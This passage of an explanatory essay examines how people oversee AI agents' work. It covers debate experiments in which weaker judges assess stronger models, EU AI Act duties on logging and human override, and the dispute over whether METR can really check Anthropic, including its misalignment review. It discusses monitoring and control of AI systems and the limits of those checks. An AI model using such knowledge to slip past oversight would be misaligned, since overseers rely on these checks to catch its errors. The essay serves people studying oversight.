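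The original authors were unusually well placed to judge because they had spent months on the same question and had their own answer to compare with the agent's. Most people who oversee AI work lack this advantage, because they use an agent when they don't yet know the answer. Kirgis and colleagues chose these graders partly because ordinary peer review is overstretched and inconsistent.

Two cases can't show how often agents fail in this way. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to an unfamiliar one. To measure how much expertise mattered, the researchers would have had to give the same results to less specialized readers and count how many accepted them.

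Expertise could matter a lot, because better links help little when readers recognize few of the errors they see. If a general reader recognizes 20% of errors (an invented figure) instead of the 80% assumed in the first section, she catches about 5% of the wrong claims instead of 20%, and perfect links would raise that only to 6%. A ministry that relies on such readers would gain much more by finding a transport modeller than by repairing citations.

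### Judging a text through someone else's quotations

A reader without the time, access or knowledge to study a source could judge an argument about it between two better-informed parties. Researchers call this debate, and several have tested it by hiding the source from the judge.

The best-known experiment is in Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models read a long story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges, who could not read the story, saw the models' arguments and quotations, and software marked each quotation that matched the story exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

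The debates therefore prevented 28 of every 40 mistakes that people would otherwise have made, without anyone having to read the story. This comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the quotations, because judges in the debates received arguments and quotations together.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues used people as the debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debaters and single advisers could both give genuine quotations from the story, but only the debates included an opponent who had read the same text and could quote what the other side had left out.

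Later work suggests that debate makes up for missing access better than for missing expertise. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones. When the debaters could read a text and the judge couldn't, debate gave better results than letting the judge answer alone. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the debaters were more capable than the judge but had no extra information. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat a single adviser on claims about COVID-19, so its benefits aren't confined to questions about stories.

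Selected evidence can therefore replace a good deal of access, but only if someone with full access looks for the passages that count against the claim and is free to show them. A company that decides which parts of its risk report to publish is closer to the single adviser. METR could in principle act as the opponent, since it read the private material and disagreed with parts of Anthropic's account. But in its assessment of research speed, it couldn't show the public most of the passages that mattered, so readers got its verdict without them.

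The questions in these experiments were also easier to settle than most questions about AI work, because the story contained the answer. Two models debating how many people will use a planned line could both quote the 2024 passenger survey without settling the question, because the line doesn't exist yet.

### Finding an error without the power to correct it

Suppose the analyst has all the files and the necessary expertise, and discovers that the forecast came from run 9, which assumed lower fares. She tells her director, who has already presented the forecast to the minister and decides to leave the error in the report.

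This adds another factor to the first section's formula: the chance that someone corrects an error after a reader catches it. If the ministry corrects half the errors its analysts report, the share of wrong claims that get corrected falls from 20% to 10%. Perfect links would raise that share to 12%, while a director who acted on every report would raise it back to 20%.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate requirements for records and authority in "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 12, developers must build these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, the logs must include at least the times of each use, the database searched,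 the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act sets no such minimum for other high-risk systems, so their developers could probably comply without recording which source a particular sentence came from.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Tools for interpreting the output appear among these requirements as one aid.

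A stop button is little use to an employee who would lose her job for pressing it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this by requiring organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act can't guarantee that a manager will welcome an override, or that the overseer will have enough time to decide whether one is needed.

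None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The rail report probably wouldn't be covered even then, because the Act doesn't list forecasting passenger numbers for a ministry as a high-risk use.

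Authority is also the main issue in a dispute about METR. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that the comparison fails because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, citing METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees.

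The point about authority is hard to dispute, because a bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order changes, while METR can only report what it finds, and sometimes only with the company's permission. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review on misalignment or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they didn't change any conclusion during the company's review of the text. Still, reviewers who know that a company can block publication might be more cautious from the start. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, which seems to weaken the charge that it is too close to the industry, though such ties could have subtler effects.

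A reviewer without formal power can also influence people who have it. The MPs' request began with METR's assessment, and Anthropic had to explain its redactions in public. But METR, which has seen the evidence, can't order Anthropic to do anything, and a parliamentary committee responsible for scrutinizing AI has so far not seen that evidence.

### Released files that nobody can search

Even if a company released every file, outsiders might learn nothing, because they couldn't find the few lines that matter in thousands of pages of logs. Supporters of better tools can reasonably make this point in reply to the argument about access.

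The study of misattributed numbers depended on both access to the files and a suitable method for tracing claims through them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues could trace individual claims without rerunning any agent because the benchmark's release included the complete working directory for every submission. It also included the source text of each paper, from which software can extract numbers and the words around them more reliably than from a PDF. But the files alone would have exposed very little, because a plain search of them misses most misattributed numbers (see the section on provenance).

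Asking whether search or access is the bottleneck can be misleading, because the benefit of improving one depends on the other. Suppose a consultancy releases 40% of the evidence the analyst needs, and she can find half of what it releases. She then has the right evidence for 20% of the claims she checks. A perfect search tool would raise this to 40%, and so would releasing twice as much evidence with the old tool. Doing both would raise it to 80%, so each improvement adds twice as much once the other is in place. Neither helps if readers have no motive to check.

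What to improve first depends mostly on who is checking. Anthropic's staff can open the unredacted report, and a programmer reviewing a colleague's code can see every line, so tools, time and expertise usually limit them more than access does. A better index to the public version would barely help METR's readers and the MPs until they can see more of the evidence.

Keeping complete records is the most urgent of these improvements, even where nobody yet has the tools or permission to read them. Someone can build a search tool years later and apply it to old logs, and a company can release a file it once withheld. But if an agent's developers never saved the seed or the log of a run, they may be unable to reconstruct what happened.
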